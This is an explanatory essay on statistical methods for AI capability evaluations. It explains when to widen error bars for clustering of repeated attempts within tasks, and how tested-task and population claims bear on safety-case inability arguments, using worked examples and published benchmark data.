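# Claims about tested tasks and claims about all relevant tasks: when clustering matters in AI capability testing

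## Tasks, attempts and the claim that a model cannot do something

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help a person cause serious harm, such as breaking into the network of a hospital or a power company. AI companies run these evaluations before they release a model, and government bodies like the UK's AI Security Institute run their own. Usually, an evaluator picks some tasks, lets the model try each one several times, and counts the successes. If the count is low enough, the evaluator concludes that the model lacks the capability. That last step is difficult because the same low count can support two different conclusions, and the right margin of error for one can be several times the right margin for the other.

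In an invented example, an evaluator gives a model 20 capture-the-flag hacking exercises. Each exercise hides a string of text, the flag, in a target system, and the model passes if it finds the flag. Much of the appeal of such exercises, according to *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), is that a computer can grade them immediately and designers can fit them to many skills and levels of difficulty. The evaluator runs the model 50 times on each exercise, and 30 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, for a score of 3%.

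Real evaluations look much like this. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint exercise in which AI safety institutes from several countries tested models on 40 professional-level capture-the-flag tasks from the Cybench collection and 79 tasks from the Intercode collection, with ten attempts at each task.

What may the evaluator with the 3% now say? There are two obvious candidates:

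1. On these 20 exercises, the model succeeds in about 3% of attempts.
2. On the hacking exercises that an attacker might face, the model succeeds in about 3% of attempts.

Both sentences give the same number, but different findings would count against them. The first would be in doubt if someone ran the same 20 exercises another thousand times and the model scored 6%. If someone found 20 other exercises and the model solved half of them every time, that would count against the second sentence but not the first, which covers only the original 20.

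A *task* is one problem or environment with a pass/fail outcome, and an *attempt* is one run of the model on one task. The *per-task success probability*, p_i, is the chance that a single attempt on task i succeeds. An *estimand* is the exact quantity that a claim is about. The first sentence is a *tested-task claim*, which concerns only the tasks that the evaluator ran, and its estimand is the average of the 20 probabilities p_1 to p_20. The second sentence is a *population claim*. Its estimand is the average success probability over a much larger set of tasks, of which the evaluator treats the 20 as a sample. Statisticians call the tasks "fixed" in a tested-task claim and "random" in a population claim, and they call the larger set a *super-population* when it is hypothetical and unlimited.

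NIST's *New Report*, the February 2026 announcement of a statistical guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes the same distinction, using the terms "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy". The choice between them can change the result of a comparison. NIST notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, but not in generalized accuracy.

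Researchers already make both kinds of claim, often without much comment. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) gives an error bar for "this fixed benchmark" and measures each run against the average for its own task, which removes stable differences between tasks from the error bar. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) runs each of its fifteen tasks five times and computes error bars by resampling whole tasks, keeping each task's five runs together. It declines to use error bars computed over single attempts, which would typically be about 1.5 times narrower. Both methods are valid, because the first paper is estimating performance on the tested tasks and the second is estimating performance on the wider set of tasks they represent.

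### Why attempts on one task resemble each other

Suppose that exercise 7 requires the model to recognise an obscure flaw in an old file-sharing program. The model either can recognise the flaw or mostly can't, and running the exercise again doesn't change which. The differences between attempts are comparatively minor, such as randomness in the model's word choice, a tool that times out or a server that answers slowly. An evaluator who has watched ten failures on exercise 7 can therefore predict the eleventh attempt fairly well, and learns little from it. A first attempt on exercise 8 is much more informative about what the model can do in general.

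The effect is large in recent data. *CWE-bench* (2026) consists of 250 tasks in which an AI agent has to repair a security flaw, with four attempts at each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed all four attempts on 138 tasks, failed all four on 68, and had mixed results on only 44. Its overall success rate was therefore between about 60% and 68%. If every attempt on every task had had that same chance of success, about 200 of the 250 tasks would have had mixed results. The pattern is similar in an older and easier setting. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems.

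Some tasks are harder than others, but that explains only part of this, because the probability p_i is specific to each pairing of model and task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 33 of the *CWE-bench* tasks that GPT-6 Astra never solved in four attempts, and GPT-6 Astra solved 17 that Claude Opus 5.5 never did.

The usual measure of the resemblance is the *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, written ρ. It is the share of the variance in attempt outcomes that comes from differences between tasks. At an ICC of 0, knowing which task an attempt was on does not help predict the result. At 1, the model either always passes a given task or always fails it. Zhou and colleagues found values from 0.59 to 0.95, depending on the model. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, found values from 0.30 to 0.77 with up to 64 attempts per question on GAIA, a set of questions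 that require reasoning and tool use. The lowest value came from GPT-4o with web search on the hardest questions, where it scored 6.6%. Claims of inability concern such low scores, and a model that mostly fails may owe its few successes partly to luck, in which case the ICC is modest.

Even a modest ICC matters a lot when there are many attempts per task. The *design effect* is the variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have if all the attempts were independent. With m attempts per task, it is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, the formula that *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) uses for repeated runs of coding tasks. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, roughly the number of independent attempts that would provide the same information.

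The 30 successes in the running example could be spread evenly across the 20 exercises or concentrated in a few. If every exercise yielded one or two, there is no sign that the exercises differ, so the estimated ICC is zero and the effective sample size is about 1,000, the same as the number of attempts. If 24 successes came on one exercise, 6 on another and none on the other 18, the score is still 3%, but the estimated ICC is about 0.39, the design effect about 20, and the effective sample size about 50. These figures are rough because the ICC is estimated from only 20 exercises. From here on, the example refers to the concentrated version, which is closer to what evaluators actually see.

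This discount applies to the population claim. An evaluator who makes a claim only about the 20 exercises has tested all 20, so differences between them add no uncertainty about their average. The common practice of pooling all the attempts and treating them as independent is therefore wrong for both claims. In the data of Zhou and colleagues, the pooled error bar was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the tested problems.

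### What an inability argument needs

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable in a stated setting. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft. An *inability argument* is the argument, within an AI safety case, that the model could not do the harmful thing even without any safeguards. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues wrote that developers largely relied on such arguments, openly or implicitly. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out the standard form. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, lists the strategies by which someone could use the model to cause an unacceptable outcome. The team then designs *proxy tasks*, which are testable stand-ins for the real harmful capability, chosen so that a model unable to do them could not carry out the strategies either. The developer then shows that the model fails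 these tasks, even after training meant to help it pass. Nobody can observe an inability directly, so the evidence is a record of failed attempts. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, this kind of argument is implicit whenever anyone uses capability evaluations to show that a system is safe. The institute adds that confidence in it should fall as scores approach the thresholds for danger, and that more capable systems will need further arguments, though it expects most of those to contain some claim of inability too.

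To show that a model *can* do something, an evaluator needs one success on one task. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, say that such a success establishes the capability conclusively. That is slightly too strong, because a grader can err and a model may have met the answer in its training data, but an evaluator can check a single success by reading the record of the run. How far the ability carries over to other settings is a separate question, as they acknowledge. To show that a model *cannot* do something, the evaluator has to make a claim about every relevant task, including tasks that nobody has written down. The 900 failures, 50 on each of eighteen exercises, include no attempts at a nineteenth exercise of that kind. The average of 3% also hides an exercise that the model solves about half the time.

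The claim also has to cover every reasonable way of using the model. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from an older generation of systems. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the memory-overflow flaws in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work. With this scaffolding, the model exploited 71% of the flaws on a single attempt and all of them when given several attempts. More attempts with the original set-up would only have made the 5% estimate more precise. Each p_i therefore depends on the set-up as well as on the model and the task.

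Barnett and Thiergart conclude from this that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capabilities. That seems right if the question is whether a model could ever do something under any set-up. It is less clearly right if the question is how often a model succeeds under a stated set-up, and many safety claims are of that kind. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a single-author paper from a security company's laboratory, works through the arithmetic. Suppose a model produces harmful output on either 1% or 0.5% of prompts. If an evaluator tries 520 prompts and sees no harmful output, the result favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1, which is respectable evidence. Even a single harmful output would favour the lower rate, since the higher rate predicts about five. But if the candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, seeing no harmful output favours the lower rate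 by only 1.3 to 1, and a single harmful output favours the higher rate.

So failures can be good evidence about rates if success would be common enough for its absence to be surprising. Kaur also assumes that the trials are approximately independent, and fifty attempts on one exercise are nothing like fifty independent trials of the wider population. By the same arithmetic, a clean record over 1,000 independent trials favours a success rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by about 150 to 1, while a clean record over 50 favours it by only about 1.3 to 1. An evaluator who sees no success in 1,000 attempts could have evidence equivalent to 1,000 independent trials, to 50, or to some number in between, and can't tell which from the record, because the ICC can't be estimated when every attempt has failed.

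Evaluators and their critics have answered this difficulty in four ways. The first is to report on the tested tasks and claim nothing about others. The second is to treat the tasks as a sample, as Mustahsan and colleagues explicitly do, and generalise from them with wider error bars. The third, taken by sceptics, is to reject both approaches because nobody sampled the tasks from any population. They argue that claims about the tested tasks alone are too narrow to bear on safety, and that broader claims have no defined population to refer to. Barnett and Thiergart point out that real-world tasks do not come from standardised test sets, and Zhou and colleagues concede that they took their own problems in order of recency, so treating them as a sample is an idealisation. The fourth is to choose tasks so easy, or so necessary to any attack, that a model that fails them could not carry out a real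 attack, which avoids the need for sampling. Goemans and colleagues take this approach when they ask developers to test at least the "easiest" *risk models*, which are described routes to harm with an actor, a method and a target.

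## When clustering widens the error bar and when it drops out

A little algebra gives the size of the gap between a tested-task claim and a population claim. Suppose an evaluator runs n tasks with m attempts at each, and the score is the share of all nm attempts that succeed. Repeating the evaluation on the same tasks would change the score a little, because chance affects whether each attempt succeeds. Picking new tasks as well would usually change it more, because the new tasks would be easier or harder. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls luck in the attempts "prediction noise" and luck in the choice of questions "data noise".

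Let W be the average over tasks of p_i(1 − p_i), which is the variance of a single attempt on task i. W is large when the model's results on the same task are erratic. Let B be the variance of the p_i themselves, which is large when the model can do some tasks and not others. Averaging over n tasks divides B by n, and averaging over nm attempts divides W by nm. So if the tasks are a random sample from an unlimited population,

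variance of the score = B/n + W/(nm).

Mustahsan and colleagues use the same formula. The two parts add because, by the law of total variance, total variance equals the average variance within groups plus the variance between the groups' averages.

The baseline is an evaluation with the same number of attempts, each on its own freshly drawn task. One such attempt has variance p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the average success probability. This equals B + W, since W is p̄ minus the average of p_i², and B is the average of p_i² minus p̄². The baseline variance is therefore (B + W)/(nm). The intraclass correlation ρ is B/(B + W).

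For the population claim, dividing the variance of the score by the baseline gives (mB + W)/(B + W), which equals 1 + (m − 1)ρ, the design effect from the first section. For the tested-task claim, the estimand is the average of the n probabilities, so the choice of tasks can't cause error and the term B/n disappears. This leaves W/(nm), and the ratio is W/(B + W), or 1 − ρ.

There is also a case in between. Suppose a company keeps a bank of N exercises, the evaluator draws n of them at random, and the claim is about the average over the whole bank. Write f for the tested fraction, n/N. The evaluator already has results for that fraction and is guessing only about the rest, so the average of the tested tasks misses the bank's average by (1 − f) times the gap between the tested and the untested tasks. The gap has variance B/n + B/(N − n), and multiplying by (1 − f)² leaves (1 − f)B/n. The factor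 1 − f is the *finite-population correction*. With it, the ratio is about 1 − ρ + (1 − f)mρ. (It is "about" because B here is the variance in an unlimited population. If B is the variance within the bank, the exact correction is (N − n)/(N − 1), which differs noticeably from 1 − f only for small banks.)

### The example in numbers

Suppose a model slightly better than the one that scored 3% solves two of the 20 exercises in 25 of 50 attempts each and never solves the other 18. It has 50 successes in 1,000 attempts, a score of 5%. If we take the observed shares as the true probabilities, W is 0.025 and B is 0.0225. They add up to 0.0475, which is 0.05 × 0.95, and ρ is about 0.47. The standard error, the square root of the score's variance, is the typical distance between the score and the quantity it estimates.

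| What the score estimates | Variance ratio | Standard error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the 20 tested tasks | 0.53 | 0.5 points | 1,900 |
| No stated target: attempts treated as independent | 1 | 0.7 points | 1,000 |
| Average over a bank of 40, half of it tested | 12.4 | 2.4 points | 81 |
| Average over an unlimited population | 24.2 | 3.4 points | 41 |

All four rows describe the same 1,000 results, but the largest standard error is nearly seven times the smallest. The figure for the bank is the least exact. If a bank of 40 contains four of these half-solved exercises, the exact correction gives 2.45 points. For the 3% model in the first section, the standard errors are 0.4 points for the tested tasks, 0.5 for independent attempts and 2.4 for an unlimited population.

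The width of an error bar grows with the square root of the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the concept to the survey statistician Leslie Kish in 1965 and gives an example in which a design effect of 1.5 makes a 95% interval about 22% wider. In the table, the design effect for an unlimited population is 24.2, so the error bar is almost five times as wide as the one for independent attempts.

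Standard errors can mislead when scores are this low. In the last row, subtracting two standard errors from 5% gives a negative number, so the evaluator would need an asymmetric interval. If every attempt had failed, all the formulas would give a standard error of zero even though the true success rate would still be uncertain, so the evaluator would need an upper bound instead.

### Why the tested-task figure is below 1

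An error bar can be narrower than the one for independent attempts even when the attempts on each task strongly resemble each other, and survey sampling explains why. If a pollster interviews people in only some of a country's towns, the towns are clusters, and the resemblance between neighbours widens the error bar because the pollster may have picked unusual towns. If the pollster instead interviews a set number of people in every town, the towns are *strata*. The resemblance then narrows the error bar, because no town can be over-represented by accident. Under a tested-task claim, the 20 exercises are strata.

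Suppose the evaluator rolled a 20-sided die to choose the exercise for each of the 1,000 attempts, instead of running each exercise 50 times. On average, 100 attempts would fall on the two exercises that the model can sometimes solve, but 90 or 110 would be common, and the score would rise or fall accordingly. This procedure has exactly the same variance as independent attempts. Running every exercise 50 times removes the random variation from the die. The 900 attempts on the other exercises add no noise, so the remaining variation comes from 100 coin flips, 50 on each of the two exercises, with a standard deviation of five successes, or 0.5 points.

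A claim about all relevant tasks also depends on which tasks happen to be sampled. If the model solves one hacking exercise in ten half the time and never solves the rest, a sample of 20 contains two of the solvable exercises on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.3. Each one adds 2.5 points to the score, so this variation alone produces a standard error of almost 3.4 points. About one sample in eight would contain none, and the evaluator would then record 1,000 failures in a row from a model whose true average is 5%.

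These ratios explain why Zhou and colleagues found the pooled error bar too narrow for new problems and too wide for the tested ones. With five attempts per problem and an ICC of 0.8, within the range they observed, the formulas give variance ratios of 4.2 for new problems and 0.2 for the tested ones. The correct error bars are then 2.05 and 0.45 times as wide as the pooled one, close to what they measured.

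Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, reran an unchanged coding agent on the same 128 tasks, and its score changed by 1.17 points. Across eight runs, the agent never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved 10, so all the noise came from the other 35. AI agents did the analysis and wrote the preprint, which is a reason for caution, but the pattern fits the algebra, because a task that the agent always or never solves adds nothing to W.

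### What more attempts can buy

Extra attempts always reduce the standard error for a tested-task claim. Going from 1,000 attempts on the 20 exercises to 10,000 would cut it from 0.5 points to 0.16. For a claim about an unlimited population of tasks, the same increase would cut the standard error only from 3.39 points to 3.36. The effective sample size for that claim can't exceed n/ρ, which is about 42 here, however many attempts the evaluator adds. Fifty attempts per exercise already bring it to 41, and five per exercise would have brought it to about 35 with a tenth of the attempts.

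An evaluator with a fixed budget who wants to make a population claim should therefore spread the attempts over as many tasks as possible. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that if B is five times W, running 400 attempts on 100 tasks gives a standard error 68% lower than running them on 10. However, this requires 100 suitable tasks, and a realistic cyberattack exercise takes far longer to build than to rerun.

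Their data include a case close to the example, GPT-4o's score of 6.6% on the hardest GAIA questions. With 64 attempts at each of the 26 questions, the standard error is about 0.5 points for those questions and 2.7 points for the population of similar questions. The published 95% interval of 1.0% to 12.2% fits the larger standard error because they treat the questions as a sample. But they also present the pooled formula as a general way to calculate standard errors, and here it would have given an interval of roughly 5.4% to 7.8%.

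The ICC is hard to estimate from a few attempts. In the same data, the estimate was 0.43 with two attempts per question and fell to 0.30 with 64. With two attempts, a question that the model solves half the time will often look like one that it always or never solves, which exaggerates the differences between questions. An evaluator making a claim about an unlimited population doesn't need the ICC to get an error bar, because the variance of the observed task averages, divided by the number of tasks, already includes both B/n and W/(nm).

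### The economists' rule for adjusting

Economists have debated the same choice for decades, usually with people in place of attempts and states or counties in place of tasks. They commonly adjusted standard errors for clustering whenever outcomes within a state were correlated, and assumed that doing so was harmless. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, rejected both ideas. They argue that the decision depends on how the researcher obtained the data, and that there are two reasons to adjust. The sampling reason applies when "there are clusters in the population that we do not see in the sample". The experimental reason applies when a researcher assigns a treatment to whole clusters at once. An evaluator measuring one model on one set-up assigns no treatments, so only the sampling reason applies.

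In their simulation, ignoring this rule made confidence intervals about seven times too wide. They created a population of ten million units in 100 equal clusters, set the treatment effect to −1 in half the clusters and +1 in the other half, and repeatedly drew a random 1% of all the units. The sample could include units from every cluster in the population of interest. Ordinary standard errors averaged 0.007, and their 95% intervals contained the true average effect 95% of the time. Clustered standard errors averaged 0.051, and their intervals contained the true average effect every time.

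If the 100 clusters had instead been a random draw from 1,000, the clustered standard errors would have been right and the ordinary ones wrong. Abadie and colleagues describe both as correct "but for different estimands". A researcher cannot tell from the sample which situation applies. The sample shows how much clusters differ, and so how much difference the adjustment would make, but it contains no information about unsampled clusters.

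In an evaluation, an ICC of 0.47 describes the model's results on 20 exercises. It would be the same whether the claim concerned only those exercises, a bank of 40 or every hacking exercise that anyone could write. An evaluator who finds a large ICC therefore can't conclude that the error bar must be wide without first specifying whether the claim covers exercises outside the test.

Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022), in the revised version published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, add that the adjustment can be partial. If a researcher has sampled a fraction q of the clusters, the correct variance is q times the variance that would apply with all clusters sampled, plus 1 − q times the fully clustered variance. Similarly, the ratio for a finite bank of tasks is f times the tested-task ratio plus 1 − f times the unlimited-population ratio. In the example, half of 0.53 plus half of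 24.2 is 12.4. Both formulas require the total number of clusters, which the company knows for its bank of 40 exercises but nobody can count for the tasks an attacker might attempt.

Their main application is a regression of earnings on college attendance for 2.6 million people in the US census. The clusters are the 50 states, Washington DC and Puerto Rico, all of which are in the data. The ordinary standard error is 0.0012, and the clustered one is 0.0269, more than 20 times as large. Their own method gives 0.0035. This is larger than the ordinary standard error because college attendance varies from state to state, a complication that doesn't arise with a plain average score.

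An unnecessarily wide error bar is a problem in safety work too. Suppose an updated model solves each of the same two exercises in 40 of 50 attempts instead of 25, raising its score from 5% to 8%. For the 20 exercises in the test, the increase is more than four times its standard error, and an evaluator should report that the model has improved on them. For hacking exercises in general, the standard error of the increase is about 2.1 points, even when the evaluator compares the models task by task, so the increase could well be due to which exercises were in the test. An evaluator who reported only the second result would miss clear evidence that the update had made the model better at something dangerous.

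The rule leaves the hardest part to the evaluator, which is deciding whether "the population of interest" contains untested tasks. For the earnings regression, the list of states is closed and anyone can check that it is complete. For a dangerous capability, the decision depends on what the score must show for the safety argument to hold, and the evaluator can't work that out from statistical theory.

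### A test on real benchmarks

The formulas come from textbooks, and until recently there was little evidence of how well they predict the behaviour of actual AI evaluations. In 2024 Evan Miller recommended clustered standard errors for questions that share a source, but he did not check his planning example against observed spread. Qiu (2026) made such a check in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, one level up from attempts and tasks. The clusters there are *sources*, the templates or code repositories that a benchmark's problems come from. Qiu estimated the ICC on pilot data and predicted how much the standard deviation of the score would grow if the same number of problems came from fewer sources. Qiu then measured the growth by drawing many small test sets from other data.

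One of the benchmarks was GSM-Symbolic, a collection of grade-school maths problems in which each template produces many variants. Qiu had a small open model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, attempt every problem 64 times. Each test set had 100 problems and the same mix of difficulty. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. Templates accounted for about three-quarters of the variance, so a second variant of a template added little information. The pilot used problems derived from 15 original questions, and the measurements used the other 85.

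The other benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software-repair tasks from 12 Python repositories. Qiu used the public results of 129 earlier submissions rather than running any models. Ten submissions chosen at random served as the pilot and the other 119 as the check. Each test set had 40 tasks. The pilot ICC was only 0.037, so repositories mattered much less than templates.

The table gives Qiu's predictions with and without the finite-population corrections. Each figure is the standard deviation of the score for that allocation, divided by the standard deviation for a spread-out baseline. The baseline is 100 separate templates for GSM-Symbolic and 40 randomly chosen tasks for SWE-bench.

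| Allocation | Predicted without corrections | Predicted with corrections | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic, 50 templates × 2 | 1.32 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| GSM-Symbolic, 20 templates × 5 | 1.99 | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| GSM-Symbolic, 10 templates × 10 | 2.77 | 3.49 | 3.52 |
| SWE-bench, 8 repositories × 5 | 1.24 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SWE-bench, 4 repositories × 10 | 1.41 | 1.13 | 1.10 |
| SWE-bench, 2 repositories × 20 | 1.56 | 1.27 | 1.25 |
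| SWE-bench, 1 repository × 40 | 1.56 | 1.24 | 1.16 |

With the corrections, the predictions are very close except in the last row. Without them, the predictions are 13–21% too low on GSM-Symbolic and 25–35% too high on SWE-bench. The errors go in opposite directions because the corrections affect different halves of the ratio. On GSM-Symbolic, the baseline used up much of the pool, including 30 of the 40 templates at the hardest level, which made it unusually precise and made the concentrated test sets look worse by comparison. On SWE-bench, the concentrated test sets used up much of the pool, so they were more precise than the uncorrected formula implies.

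In the row with eight repositories, only 10 of the 12 repositories had the five tasks that the allocation required, and each test set drew on eight of those ten. The correction therefore multiplies the variance between repositories by 1 − 8/10, leaving a fifth of it. The random baseline, meanwhile, lets the share of tasks from each repository fluctuate, much as the 20-sided die does in the hacking example. As a result, the "clustered" test sets were slightly more precise than random ones, even though tasks from the same repository still resembled each other. This holds for a claim about the benchmark, but a claim about Python repositories in general would have to include the other four-fifths of the variance between repositories.

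Choosing repositories with equal probability changed the average score as well as its precision. Small repositories got more weight than they have in the benchmark, and the average came out 3 to 4 points too low. A narrow error bar is not much use if the average is biased, and the formulas in this section cover only the error bar.

The figures in the table are medians, and single predictions were less accurate. On GSM-Symbolic, they were off by between −13% and +16%, depending on which questions were in the pilot. The ICC also varied widely between SWE-bench submissions, with the middle 90% ranging from 0.007 to 0.073, so Qiu offers the prediction as a planning figure for a typical submission. Neither benchmark measures a dangerous capability, and both have success rates well above those that matter for inability arguments. The check is good evidence that the variance formulas work for average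 scores on real benchmarks, but weaker evidence about scores near zero.

Widening the error bars by the square root of the estimated design effect is less reliable when attackers can retry. In Qiu's tests of single attempts, nominal 95% intervals widened this way contained the true score 93–98% of the time on the concentrated test sets. For pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts at a problem succeeds, that share fell on GSM-Symbolic to 85% with 20 templates and 76% with 10.

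Qiu also tried to estimate the variance between sources from the concentrated test sets alone, by resampling whole sources. On SWE-bench, nominal 95% intervals built this way contained the true score 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one, since a single repository provides no information about how repositories differ. An evaluator with few sources has to get that information elsewhere, for example from earlier models' results on the same benchmark.

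### Attempts, tasks and sources of tasks

Attempts are grouped within tasks, and tasks are often grouped by source. At each level, an evaluator has to decide whether the claim extends beyond what was tested. For attempts it almost always does, because the 1,000 runs in the logs matter only as evidence of what the model would do in the next run. If the claim covered only those runs, the score would be an exact count with no error bar.

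Evaluations differ in how they treat tasks and sources. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants, has 213 scenarios in three domains. Its variance analysis treats the domains as fixed and the scenarios and repeated trials as random, so its results generalise to new scenarios only within those three domains. Differences between scenarios accounted for 27–31% of the variance in whether the assistant completed its task.

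Kaur applies the design effect to harmful test prompts, which developers often produce by rewording a modest number of templates. Even with an ICC of 0.1 between prompts from one template, 25 prompts per template give a design effect of 3.4, so the effective sample size is only 29% of the number of prompts. Templates rarely produce equal numbers of prompts, but according to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, using the average cluster size is a reasonable approximation.

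A grouping can also explain a lot of variance without widening the error bar. MATH-500, a set of competition problems, has no labelled sources, so Qiu grouped its problems by subject and difficulty and found an ICC of 0.40. When each test set consisted of 12 of the 35 groups, chosen at random, intervals that ignored the grouping contained the true score only 58% of the time. The same kind of interval contained it 99% of the time when every test set had the same mix of groups. The problems were equally correlated in both cases, but the mix of groups varied by chance in the first case and was fixed in the second.

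In the hacking example, suppose the 20 exercises come from four families of five: web applications, cryptography, reverse engineering and network protocols. Both exercises that the model sometimes solves are web exercises. The variance B of 0.0225 then splits into 0.0075 between families and 0.015 between exercises of the same family. With this extra level, the formula for the variance of the score becomes 0.0075/4 + 0.015/20 + 0.025/1,000. A term drops out if the test contained everything at that level that the claim covers.

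For a claim about the 20 exercises, only the last term counts and the standard error is 0.5 points, as before. If the claim covers new exercises from the same four families in equal numbers, the middle term also counts and the standard error is 2.8 points. If it covers new families as well, all three terms count and the standard error is about 5.1 points, on a score of 5%. The earlier figure of 3.4 points assumed that the exercises had been drawn one by one from the whole population, regardless of family. Four families give only a very rough estimate of the differences between families, and more exercises from those four would do little to improve it.

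## The case for claims about the tested tasks only

The smallest of the three standard errors just worked out for the hacking example, 0.5 points, is the only one that needs no assumption about where the exercises came from. The other two treat the exercises as random draws from a larger set, but somebody wrote or chose them. The case for tested-task claims is that an evaluator should claim no more than the data support, and the data cover 20 named exercises.

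Claims about all relevant tasks usually rest on an assumption that the test results can't support. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, asks evaluators to suppose that their questions were drawn at random from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, constructs intervals that don't need this assumption. If the attempts are independent, these intervals contain the true value at least as often as stated, whatever the per-task success probabilities are. Ye's extreme case is a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. It scores exactly 50% every time, but a method designed for sampled problems would still put a margin of error around that score.

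A tested-task claim predicts what a rerun would show, so it assumes that the set-up stays the same and that the attempts are independent. Zhou and colleagues point out that a provider could break that independence by caching answers or changing how it serves the model partway through. But anyone with the exercises and the set-up can test the prediction by running them again. To test a population claim, someone would have to find or build new exercises, and then argue about whether they were the right ones.

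### NIST's two accuracies

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), the statistical guide that NIST announced in February 2026. They define benchmark accuracy as "performance conditioned on a fixed benchmark", taking the list of questions as given. They define generalized accuracy as performance on all potential test items similar to those in the benchmark.

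NIST tested 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test), and compared three ways of computing an interval. The usual method, the simple average, divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. The "regression-free" method also averages scores, but it runs more trials per question and uses a formula suited to the accuracy being estimated. A *generalized linear mixed model*, or GLMM, estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question, and treats the difficulties as random. The table gives NIST's comparison for GPQA-Diamond.

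| Method | Interval for benchmark accuracy | Interval for generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | Much too wide | Valid, but the widest of the three |
| Regression-free | Valid | Valid and narrower |
| GLMM | – | Narrowest, with more assumptions |

The simple average gives too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy because it counts differences in difficulty between questions as uncertainty. Even with one trial per question, the correct variance is only 1 − ρ times the variance the simple average gives, and more trials reduce it further. But an evaluator can't compute the narrower interval from a single run of the benchmark, because one pass or fail on a question doesn't show whether the model would get the same result again. In the data of Zhou and colleagues, two or three runs were enough.

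NIST observed that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* gives a hypothetical case that shows how. Model A answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and model B answers 52, and both would give the same answers on every rerun. B is therefore better by two on those 100 questions, with no uncertainty. But if the questions are a sample, each model's number of correct answers would typically vary by about five from one set of 100 to the next, so a lead of two is very little evidence that B is better on the questions they were drawn from.

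A benchmark can measure benchmark accuracy precisely and generalized accuracy imprecisely. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, word problems about simple tables and judgements about whether an argument is logically valid. NIST found that the models were more consistent on individual table questions than on individual logic questions, but that their performance varied more between table questions. With equal numbers of questions and trials, the table questions would therefore give a narrower interval than the logic questions for benchmark accuracy, but a wider one for generalized accuracy.

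### Thresholds and regression checks

Sometimes the tested tasks are the target because a rule names them. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) suggests that a developer could define a dangerous level of skill at finding software flaws as a test score, as the number of flaws found from a given list, or as "high-school level performance". Only the first two refer to particular tasks. The paper also recommends that developers agree on thresholds at the design stage instead of debating them once the results are in, which is much easier with a named list.

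Anthropic used a threshold of this kind in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the report that accompanied the model's release in February 2026. The threshold was an average pass rate above 50%, over ten trials, on 45 of the harder tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The model solved 21.7 tasks on average, just under the threshold of 22.5.

If the ICC were 0.8, within the range Zhou and colleagues found on other coding problems, the standard error would be about 0.5 problems for those 45 and about 3 for similar problems in general. A shortfall of 0.8 problems would then be reasonable evidence that the model was below the line on the named suite, but almost no evidence about where it stood on such problems generally. Anthropic's underlying concern was general, however, since the 45 problems stood in for the ability to reliably complete most tasks that would take an entry-level engineer two to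 eight hours.

A claim about the tested tasks can establish whether a model crossed a threshold, but not whether the threshold was set in the right place. In a draft framework, xAI (2025) proposed a threshold on a virology test and gave 15% as an example, compared with 22.1% for the average expert virologist. The framework it published later that year accepted deployment if the model's dishonesty rate was below one in two on a benchmark called MASK. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a LessWrong post, objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk from misaligned models. Measuring the dishonesty rate more precisely would not address that objection. xAI (2026) says in its June framework that its final decision also reflects an overall judgement of all the available evidence.

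A regression check is a purer case. The evaluator reruns a fixed suite on each new version and asks what has changed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends keeping the results for every item, since they show which tasks changed and whether the overall result depends on a few of them. If a model went from no successes on one hacking exercise to 20 in 50 attempts, its average over the 20 exercises would rise by only two percentage points. But however that exercise had been chosen, the evaluator would know that the model had gained an ability and could read the logs to see how it solved the exercise.

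### Showing that a new model does no better than a deployed one

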